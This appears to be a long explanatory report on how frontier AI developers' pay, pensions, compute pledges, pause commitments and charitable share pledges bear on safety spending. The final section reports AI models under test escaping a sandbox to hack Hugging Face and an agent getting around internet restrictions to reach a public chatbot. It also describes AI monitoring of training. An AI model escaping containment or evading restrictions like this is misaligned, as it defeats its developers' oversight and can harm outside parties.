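Unvested shares do less to keep staff as the share price falls. If an employee has $5 million of unvested shares, a competitor would need to offer $4 million to make up for them after a 20 percent fall, but only $1 million after an 80 percent fall. Unvested shares would therefore help to keep staff through a short delay, but would help much less in a long halt that investors expected to end the company's growth.

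The post recommends that companies warn employees early, keep an up-to-date plan for reorganizing, and offer unhappy employees paid time off, for several years if necessary. It also favors agreements between companies to pause together and a culture that values small sacrifices for safety. One commenter proposes giving every employee a second role, a "pause role," in advance. Another thinks this would be easier than it sounds, since software companies reorganize often and the people who run servers or clean data could keep doing much the same work.

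A year's paid leave for 1,000 employees would cost Anthropic about $480 million at its average non-stock pay, less than 1 percent of its cash. Replacing shares with money by buying out every outstanding option and RSU at $83 would cost about $227 billion, more than the company has. It could still pay more of future compensation in cash, or buy back shares only from the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

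It is awkward for a public company to warn its staff early that a pause is likely. If executives told 5,300 employees, those employees would have information that could move the share price, and the law would forbid them to trade on it. Anthropic's trading plans reduce this difficulty because employees choose their sales in advance. According to Mint, Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees, says the rules could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff. But the same rules stop employees from selling quickly before a pause, so they remain exposed to the fall in the share price.

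A more pessimistic commenter argues that no payment scheme would be enough. Companies that paused would give up their lead and spend their savings on idle researchers, while thousands of newcomers learned the same skills elsewhere. This argument applies to companies that pause without their rivals, however staff are paid, and would be weaker if the large developers paused together.

### Staff who want to slow down

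Many employees have called for slower AI development even though it would probably cost them money, so owning shares does not determine everyone's opinion. But signing a letter is easier than living through a long fall in the share price, and the people who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues.

Anthropic interviewers have reportedly asked candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sank the company's stock. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). One candidate wrote anonymously that they told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees dispute that this specific question is part of the process, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s ‘Mission Vs Profit’ Test*.

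A company probably learns little from such a question. Some candidates pay coaches thousands of dollars to prepare, and the answer the company wants is easy to guess. Candidates also have no shares yet, and may feel differently once they hold $10 million worth.

Anthropic's voting rules favor employees who have given up part of their financial stake. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zvi reports that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares the employee has pledged to charity, which Anthropic encourages by matching donations. Together, these employees and the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and choose most of the board. An employee who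 has pledged half their shares personally loses half as much in a pause, and the charity loses the rest.

### Cutting or cancelling grants

Unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves. If the engineer with the $400,000 grant resigned after 18 months, shares worth $150,000 at the original share price would have vested and $250,000 worth would lapse. The company would avoid future expense and dilution, though it might have to offer a new grant to a replacement.

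A company can also make future grants smaller without a supplier's consent, and the saving in expense grows as older grants finish vesting. But employees may leave for competitors that still pay more, and safety researchers may be among the first to go. A company that cut everyone's grants to fund more safety research could end up with fewer people able to do it.

Vested shares belong to the employee, and the company normally has no right to take them back. But in May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that employees leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His choice is evidence that some employees will accept a large loss over safety, and it is better evidence than an interview answer.

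Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the threat from its exit papers, told former employees that they would keep their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. Later that year it promised former employees the same access to share sales as current employees. This access mattered because OpenAI was, and still is, private, so people who own its shares outright depend on company-arranged sales to turn most of them into cash.

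## Pension and retirement contributions

Frontier AI developers also pay into their employees' retirement savings. Under some types of plan, an employer can make a single promise and then owe more each year for decades. Anthropic has disclosed some figures, and its cost is still very small.

### Defined contribution and defined benefit

In a defined-contribution plan, the employer must pay a set amount, usually a percentage of salary, into an account that belongs to the employee. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has such a plan and "has no further payment obligations" after it has paid its contributions, according to OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements*. The employee bears the risk that the investments do badly. *Stochastic model of a pension plan* (2014) cites an estimate that people who pay in for 40 years may get only half the retirement income they could have expected.

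In a defined-benefit plan, the employer owes each retiree an income for life, however long the retiree lives and whatever the plan's investments earn. A typical formula promises one-sixtieth of final salary for each year of service, so an engineer who retires on $240,000 after 20 years gets $80,000 a year. *Robust equilibrium strategies in a defined benefit pension plan game* (2021) explains that a plan is underfunded if its assets are worth less than the benefits it has promised. The employer then has to try to close the gap.

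### How the cost can rise without a new decision

Suppose an employee earns $200,000 and gets a 5 percent raise every year. The employer's cost in the fifth year depends heavily on what it promised in the first:

| Employer's promise | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent of pay | $8,000 | $9,724 |
| 4 percent of pay, rising by one point a year | $8,000 | $19,448 |
| Matching the employee's own contribution, which rises in the same way | $8,000 | $19,448 |
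| The same match, capped at 4 percent of pay | $8,000 | $9,724 |

Under a schedule set by British law, the minimum pension contribution for employers in general rose from 1 percent of a band of earnings to 2 percent in April 2018 and 3 percent in April 2019.

Defined-benefit plans can become more expensive even if the employer hires nobody, promises no new benefits, and keeps pay and contribution rates the same. If a plan must pay $1 million in 20 years and its investments are expected to earn 5 percent a year, it needs about $377,000 today. If the expected return falls to 4 percent, it needs about $456,000. An employer that had set aside $377,000 would then be about $79,000 short and would have to pay about $16,000 a year, before interest, to close the gap over five years.

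### Anthropic's UK accounts

Anthropic's British subsidiary spent more than ten times as much on pensions in 2024 as in 2023. The table uses figures from City AM's *Anthropic*:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6 | 43 |
| Pension costs | £36,313 | £380,976 |
| Pension cost per employee | £6,052 | £8,860 |
| Wages | £1.6 million | £12.3 million |
| Pension costs as a share of wages | 2.3% | 3.1% |
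| Total staff costs | £3.6 million | £24 million |
| Pension costs as a share of staff costs | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Hiring accounts for £224,000 of the £345,000 increase, or 65 percent. This is based on the 2023 cost per employee, at which pensions for 43 people would have cost about £260,000. The remaining £121,000 reflects a higher cost per employee, which would have added £17,000 if the company had kept only its original six employees.

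Average wages rose by only 7 percent, so the cost per employee rose mainly because contributions grew as a share of wages. A scheduled increase could have this effect, but delayed pension enrollment in 2023 is a simpler explanation. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* gives the subsidiary's date of incorporation as January 19, 2023, so 2023 was its first year. British employers may wait up to three months before enrolling a new employee in a pension, and these gaps would lower the average most in a year when everyone was new.

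Anthropic also chose to increase its headcount, and no earlier commitment required it to. It would have owed no pension contributions for the new employees if it had not hired them.

Pensions are a small fraction of staff costs partly because employers usually base contributions on salary and exclude share awards. The British subsidiary's share-based pay was £9.6 million in 2024, about 25 times its pension costs. In Ireland, Anthropic recorded €8.4 million of share-based pay and €4.9 million of salaries for an average of 22 employees in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026). A 4 percent pension contribution on those salaries would cost €196,000, or 1.5 percent of salaries and share awards combined.

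### Anthropic's US plan

Anthropic's American employees have a 401(k), the most common kind of defined-contribution plan at US companies. Anthropic reported in its return for 2024 on the Department of Labor's *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2024) that it matches employees' contributions up to 4 percent of their pay. That year the company contributed about $6.5 million and employees contributed $11.1 million, while the number of participants rose from 282 to 896.

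Anthropic's 401(k) plan automatically enrolls new employees at a contribution of 4 percent, which earns the full company match. If an employee later saves 10 percent, Anthropic pays no more. US law requires many 401(k) plans set up since the end of 2022 to raise employees' contributions automatically each year. Anthropic's plan is exempt because it dates from January 2022, but the cap on the match would have limited the company's cost anyway.

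Tax rules limit how much of an employee's pay can count toward the match, and the limit rises automatically with inflation. It was $345,000 in 2024 and is $360,000 in 2026, so the most that Anthropic can owe for one employee has risen slightly, from $13,800 to $14,400 a year.

Under this limit, the match would cost Anthropic at most about $76 million a year if all of its roughly 5,300 employees were on the 2024 terms. That would be about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual staff costs at the third quarter's rate, which include benefits according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant*. It would be 0.1 percent of the $70.7 billion of compute and related payments due in the year after September 2026.

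Retirement savings also give employees less of a stake in the company's success than shares do. Anthropic's matching contributions belong to the employee immediately, so someone who resigned over a safety dispute would keep all of them. At the end of 2024 the plan held mutual funds, a money market fund and cash, so a safety pause that cut Anthropic's share price would have little direct effect on these savings.

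### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Less is public about the other two developers. MyPlanIQ's *OPENAI 401(K) PLAN Investment Options* lists the funds that OpenAI's American employees can choose but does not list any employer contribution amount. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes only shortened accounts, with no pension figure. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 explain that other companies in the Alphabet group employ its workforce, so its accounts are a poor guide to what its researchers' pensions cost.

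None of the three developers is known to have a defined-benefit plan or to have promised a scheduled increase in its contribution rate. This is least certain for Google DeepMind, because its staff may belong to plans that Alphabet runs for a much larger workforce.

A scheduled British tax increase could affect all three. Many British employees give up part of their salary, which their employer pays into their pension instead, and neither side currently pays National Insurance, a payroll tax, on that money. The government intends to limit this exemption to £2,000 per employee per year from April 2029, according to Mayer Brown's *Employee Pension Contributions and Salary Sacrifice Arrangements* (2026). For an employee who gives up £10,000 of salary, the employer would owe tax on £8,000, or £1,200 a year at the present rate of 15 percent. If all 43 of Anthropic's British employees in 2024 had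 given up that amount, the extra cost would have been about £52,000 a year. Anthropic has not said whether it offers such an arrangement.

### Reducing contributions

An employer can usually reduce its future contributions, but it can't take back what employees have already earned.

In the United States, Anthropic has the right to end its 401(k) plan, subject to federal pension law, and employees would keep their accounts. It could also keep the plan and drop the match at the start of a new year. Suspending the match mid-year is somewhat harder. Anthropic uses a "safe harbor" match, which is generous enough to exempt the plan from certain annual tests of whether it favors highly paid staff. An employer that suspends such a match must normally give employees at least 30 days' notice, pay the match on wages earned until the suspension takes effect, and then pass the tests for that year. It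 must also either be running at a loss or have warned employees beforehand that it might suspend the match.

Employees and the Department of Labor can take legal action over money that an employer owes to a retirement plan. The amounts are small at Anthropic, which owed its plan $265,695 in employer contributions at the end of 2024. The company also disclosed that about $358,000 of employees' own contributions, nearly all from 2024, had reached the plan late, and that it had corrected this.

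In Britain, an employer must keep paying at least the legal minimum pension contribution, which is 3 percent of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, or £1,321 a year for an employee earning £50,270 or more. If Anthropic had paid only this minimum in 2024, it would have saved about £324,000. But according to Mayer Brown, if a higher contribution is part of an employment contract, the employer is likely to need the employee's consent to change it. Employers with at least 50 employees must also normally consult them for 60 days before reducing pension contributions. Anthropic's British subsidiary was just below that size in 2024.

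A defined-benefit plan is much harder for a company to exit. The company can stop employees from earning further benefits, but it still owes the pensions they have already earned. If interest rates fall or retirees live longer than expected, its deficit payments can rise for many years after it closes the plan.

### Evidence that pension payments displace other spending

Compulsory pension payments have led some companies to cut other spending. The best-known evidence comes from *Investment and Financing Constraints* (Rauh 2006), which studied a large sample of US firms with defined-benefit plans. Comparing firms with large and small pension deficits would be misleading, because a struggling firm may have both a large deficit and few projects worth investing in. To address this, Rauh used the US funding rules, under which the compulsory payment rose sharply when a plan's funding fell below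 certain levels. Two firms with similar deficits could therefore owe very different sums.

Firms invested roughly 60 to 70 cents less in buildings and equipment for each additional dollar they had to pay into their pension plans. The effect was especially clear among firms likely to have trouble raising money, such as those with poor credit ratings. Rauh found that investment also fell in response to the part of the payments that came only from unexpected movements in financial markets, which makes it less likely that poor business prospects explain the result.

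*Financing Constraints and the Cost of Capital* (Campbell, Dhaliwal and Schwartz, 2012) found that higher compulsory pension payments raised the return that investors demanded, but only at firms that already had more trouble raising outside money. Share prices also fell further at such firms when pension payments used up their cash, according to Franzoni's *Underinvestment vs. overinvestment*. That study also considers the opposite problem, that managers with plenty of cash may invest too much. In that case, a compulsory payment would displace some spending that the company was better off without.

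These results are a poor guide to how pensions affect safety spending at AI developers. The firms in the studies owed retirement incomes to current and future retirees, while Anthropic owes a percentage of current pay and can stop the match. Its contributions are also too small to matter. Even if Rauh's estimate applied to the whole $76 million ceiling, other spending would fall by only about $50 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in interest on its cash about every nine days in the first half of 2026. The studies measured capital spending, the cost of capital and share prices, so they offer no direct evidence on whether managers under pressure would cut safety research first.

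The findings may be more relevant to compute contracts. A payment to repair a pension deficit uses cash and buys nothing new, much like a true-up payment to a cloud company. OpenAI, which still depends on new funding, is closer to the constrained firms in these studies than Anthropic is. But most compute payments buy capacity that can earn revenue, so they probably displace less other spending than Rauh's 60 to 70 cents per dollar.

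## Pledges of compute, restraint and shares

Anthropic owes its retirement match to specific employees, who can sue if it doesn't pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made long-term promises meant to improve safety or benefit the public. Most of these promises aren't owed to any particular person or organization, and the companies have already dropped or redefined some of them.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

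In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team and aimed to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period.

This wording fixed the base in July 2023. OpenAI's later purchases did not count, so the pledge shrank relative to the company as the company grew. OpenAI also didn't specify whether the team would get a fifth of the base every year or a fifth in total, spread over the four years. The difference is large, as OpenAI's own growth figures show. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025:

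| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Pledged share of it, if the team got a fifth of the 2023 base every year | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Pledged share of it, if the team got a fifth in total over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The table uses 2023 capacity as the base. The true base may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, the pledge sounded like a fifth of the company's compute but would probably have taken only a few percent of it by the third year.

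OpenAI reportedly didn't deliver even that. In May 2024 Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike moved to Anthropic.

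In August 2024, after a group of US senators had asked about OpenAI's July 2023 pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as the same promise, but the terms had changed. If the 20 percent now applied to all of OpenAI's current compute, it would have been about 0.38 gigawatts in 2025, more than nine times a fifth of the 2023 capacity. But the new purpose was also much broader than the original one, which was research on controlling future systems. "Safety efforts" can include testing products and filtering harmful requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

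OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version. The original four years end in July 2027.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised restraint instead of resources. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. It promised to pause if its models' abilities grew faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

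Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it was certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Anthropic now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it grades itself against. According to Anthropic, it also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, subject to review by independent outsiders.

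Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He thinks one company's pause would not make the world safer if the others carried on. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone without help from regulators.

The strength of Kaplan's argument depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from whichever company first reaches some level of capability, a pause by one developer delays it by at most that developer's lead over its nearest rival, and may leave a less careful company in front. But if a developer's own model might escape its control or help someone build a weapon, holding that model back reduces the risk regardless of what rivals do. The old promise covered both situations, and the argument is a good reason to drop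 it only in the first.

Critics see the removal as proof that companies keep such promises only while they require little sacrifice. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an engineer's post on Tech Trenches, accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it worrying because the promise could disappear without anyone lying or forcing Anthropic to drop it. The post lists the company's valuation as about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise still stood, and $380 billion when it removed the promise.

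The author doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. The dates are weak evidence that it did, because Anthropic was growing so fast that any change of policy would have coincided with a record valuation. Still, a pause had become far more expensive. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments to suppliers grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, while it dropped an obligation that only it could enforce.

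In June 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing down. Anthropic would pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Zvi finds the same position in the prospectus: Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this conditional pledge, because at least one competitor will always refuse. Governments could prove that prediction wrong by requiring everyone to slow down together. A conditional offer can also make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, since each company knows in advance that another is willing. But until a pause can be verified, the pledge doesn't restrict Anthropic's spending or training plans.

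### Five percent for a Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's largest promises to the public are in shares. It announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, or 5 percent of the company counting all options and other rights to shares. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) valued the stake at about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23.

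The board may give the fund another 2 percent of the company for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, so the first addition could come at $124.50. At that price the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2 percent about $42 billion. The fund would then hold roughly $148 billion, more than twice its value at the offering price, although the share price would have risen by only half.

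The steps resemble the share awards that some companies promise their chief executives for reaching a high valuation. Anthropic made the comparison itself and said it was directing that equity to the public benefit instead, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. But a chief executive who reaches a target usually has a contractual right to the shares, while the fund has no such right because each addition is at the board's discretion, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports.

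The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its Anthropic shares carry no votes while the fund holds them. Anthropic has not yet published the fund's rules or a timetable for spending. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that the company is considering large donations to traditional nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". The company gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

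### Matching employees' donations

Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of its staff take part. It adds three shares for each one pledged by employees who joined earlier, and one for each one pledged by those who joined later, according to plan documents filed with its prospectus.

It reportedly also lowered the maximum. Until 2024 an employee could pledge up to half of an equity grant for matching, and from 2025 a new hire could pledge only a quarter. For two employees who each receive 100,000 shares and pledge as much as they can, the change looks like this:

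| | Joined by 2024 | Joined from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Total for charity | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
| Value at $83 a share | $16.6 million | $4.2 million |

Anthropic's own contribution falls by five-sixths, but the company reportedly kept the three-for-one match for employees who had joined and pledged under the old terms. When a company has made a promise to particular people as part of their pay, it changes the offer only for people who have not yet accepted it.

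TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and Anthropic will add roughly $53 billion. That is about $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If every pledge is matched at one of the two ratios, about two-thirds of the pledged stock is on the older terms. At the same share price, the match comes to about 558 million shares, in line with the more than 550 million that Anthropic has reserved for the program.

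### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Together they own about 1.7 billion shares, according to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express, so the pledges cover about 1.36 billion. The Associated Press, in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values them at $112 billion at the offering price.

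Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and are not legally binding. The founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

The four pools of shares vary in size and all depend on the same price:

| | Shares, million | Share of the company | Value at $83, $ billion | Value if the price halved, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
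| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% | 70 | 35 |
| Employees' pledges | 242 | 1.4% | 20 | 10 |
| Anthropic's match | 558 | 3.3% | 46 | 23 |
| Founders' pledges | 1,361 | 8.0% | 113 | 56 |

The pledges of Anthropic shares add up to about 18 percent of the company, worth about $250 billion. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20 percent, and the difference may come from the estimate of employees' pledges. The founders' pledges, which are the easiest to withdraw, make up nearly half of the value.

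None of the pools can provide much money immediately. The sale restrictions on employees' shares also delay most of their gifts, and the founders must keep some of their shares for up to a year after the offering. Money that employees give through a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities, may take even longer to reach charities. Canelakes points out that such funds have no minimum yearly payout.

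### Little of this is a safety budget

Anthropic's stated uses for the Public Benefit Fund don't include its own safety work. The founders' and employees' gifts will go to outside charities, so they can't pay for more safety researchers at Anthropic either.

Anthropic's cash gifts so far follow the same pattern. It has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million to a program that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift may well make AI safer, but it funds politics rather than research.

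Some of the money from shares will probably reach outside safety research. Coefficient Giving, a funder set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists AI safety among its causes, and the couple moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Many people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and takes the risks of AI seriously. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times report that more than 60 current and former employees have promised to give at least a tenth of their income to charity. Global poverty and animal welfare also have strong support in the movement, so AI safety will have to compete with them for donations.

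If even 5 percent of the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match went to safety research over ten years, it would provide about $330 million a year at $83 a share. That is nearly half of what Anthropic roughly spends on safety compute. Outside groups could use the money to test models without depending on a developer's budget. But they would still need the developers' permission to study unreleased models, and many groups' income would depend on the success of the company they were examining.

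Another problem is that a developer may most need outside help with safety when its revenue is falling, and its share price would probably be falling then too. If a long safety pause cut Anthropic's share price by 20 percent, the four pools would lose about $50 billion. Charities that had planned around the money would then have a reason to hope for a short pause.

Sam Bankman-Fried promised his cryptocurrency fortune to effective-altruist causes, then lost all of it when his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* notes that the new wealth comes from companies with real revenue. That makes another collapse much less likely, but an ordinary fall in the share price would still reduce what charities receive.

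The pledges may still affect safety decisions inside Anthropic. Like employees who pledge shares, the founders have less of their own money at stake in a pause. A 20 percent fall from the offering price would cost each founder about $4 billion on paper, but only $800 million of that would be money they meant to keep. The pledges therefore offer some protection against greed, but they don't help if a founder wants a high share price in order to give more away.

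Giving away shares uses almost no cash, so it barely changes the uncommitted remainder in the year of the gift, but Anthropic could have sold those shares. The 846.8 million shares in the fund were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, enough to pay for a century of safety compute at the present rate. Anthropic already has plenty of cash, though, so the fund is unlikely to be the reason if its safety work is underfunded.

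### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, an older and more powerful nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26 percent of it, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

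The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health research and on "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of protecting society from AI risks. It set no deadline. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these and other causes. At that minimum rate, it would take 25 years to spend $25 billion.

Both plans therefore depend on selling shares at a good price. Unlike Anthropic's fund, the Foundation has promised a sum. But it must find private buyers for its shares until OpenAI goes public, while Anthropic's shares now trade on a stock market. The Foundation also gets no cash from a rise in OpenAI's valuation unless it sells shares.

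The AI resilience money could pay for outside safety research, but OpenAI's own safety teams still depend on the company's budget. The Foundation's influence over those teams comes from its legal powers. It appoints the company's board, and under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee at the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee can do this without making a grant and whatever the share price, but its members must be willing to act. When the arrangement began, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

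### Who could go to court

If Anthropic spends less with Google than it committed to, Google can sue for a sum that both sides can calculate. The claim would still hold if managers, priorities or public opinion changed.

Nobody had a similar claim to OpenAI's compute. A public announcement is not normally a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise for someone who suffered a loss by relying on it. A researcher who turned down another job to join the Superalignment team could have tried this argument, but would first have had to prove how much compute OpenAI had promised. The researchers' practical remedy was to resign, as Leike did, which embarrassed OpenAI but did not get his team more compute.

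Anthropic's promise to pause was just as hard to enforce, because the company wrote the policy, judged its own compliance, and could rewrite the policy. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but no outsider is known to have had the right to demand it.

Anthropic's legal purpose is only slightly firmer. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) contrasts this purpose with the company's largely inescapable debts to suppliers. The prospectus contains the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times and a warning that Anthropic may not achieve it. The column concludes that public shareholders can do nothing if the company's managers fall short.

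Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. They would seldom win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal conflict of interest. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if the company's models harm them. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

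Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to deal with this weakness. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original design, which they helped draft as the company's lawyers. The trust serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. Only the company, or stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could sue to enforce it. A supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent.

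The trust's power is currently limited to appointments. It elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that appointment needs approval from a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. If directors abandoned a safety pledge, the trustees could replace some of them but couldn't order the company to keep the pledge.

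The share pledges have a shared purpose but differ in how enforceable they are. An employee who pledged under the three-for-one match probably has the best claim, because the terms are specific and formed part of a job offer. The Public Benefit Fund has shares but no independent owner who could sue Anthropic over them. A charity that hopes for a founder's money has no claim until the founder hands it over. The word "revocable" in the prospectus also makes it hard for an investor to complain of a broken promise.

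As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for its charitable purposes, and the attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't. But they couldn't easily force it to spend $25 billion by a particular date, because it never promised to meet a deadline.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, also makes some safety promises enforceable. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is about what Anthropic will owe for seven minutes of compute and related services in the coming year. Developers write their own frameworks and can change the terms if they publish their reasons. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary.

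Publicity may have more effect than the fine. Gadinis thinks the pressure on a listed company to answer questions could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's legal structure. Investors would ask about a pledge that threatened revenue, but they might ask the company to drop it.

A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly could give an outside party a claim on its compute or shares. It could sign a contract that entitles a university or public testing institute to a set amount of computing time each year, with a cash payment for any shortfall, similar to the commitments Anthropic has made to its cloud suppliers. One percent of Anthropic's compute and related payments for the coming year would roughly equal its spending on safety compute. Or it could give shares to an independent charity that funds safety research. Either promise would be hard to break, but Anthropic couldn't take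 the money back if it later needed it for its own safety work.

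## The training delays of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its strongest models and cancelled the planned release of another. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies had large fixed bills for computing capacity at the time, and neither is known to have broken or renegotiated a supply contract to make these changes.

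| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | some reinforcement learning | two weeks | smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | at most 11 days | work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | a release planned for October | cancelled | work on the same base model |
| Anthropic, next model | pretraining | at least six weeks, until January 2027 | smaller research projects |

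Both companies went on selling their existing models throughout.

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped using its strongest models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume.

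OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. It normally follows pretraining, the first stage, which usually uses the most compute. OpenAI said it halted the training because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

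OpenAI continued smaller training runs to check how its models behaved. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published the post, and many jobs involving Astra couldn't resume until the company had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It also greatly expanded its monitoring, in which other AI systems check what its models do during training and tests. OpenAI said this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being checked, so monitoring $1 billion of compute would cost about $200 million. Over a year, monitoring would use as much compute as the monitored activity uses in about ten weeks, which is five times what OpenAI would waste by leaving the same chips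 idle for two weeks. OpenAI's lasting safety measures may therefore take more compute than its pauses.

### The September pause

On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

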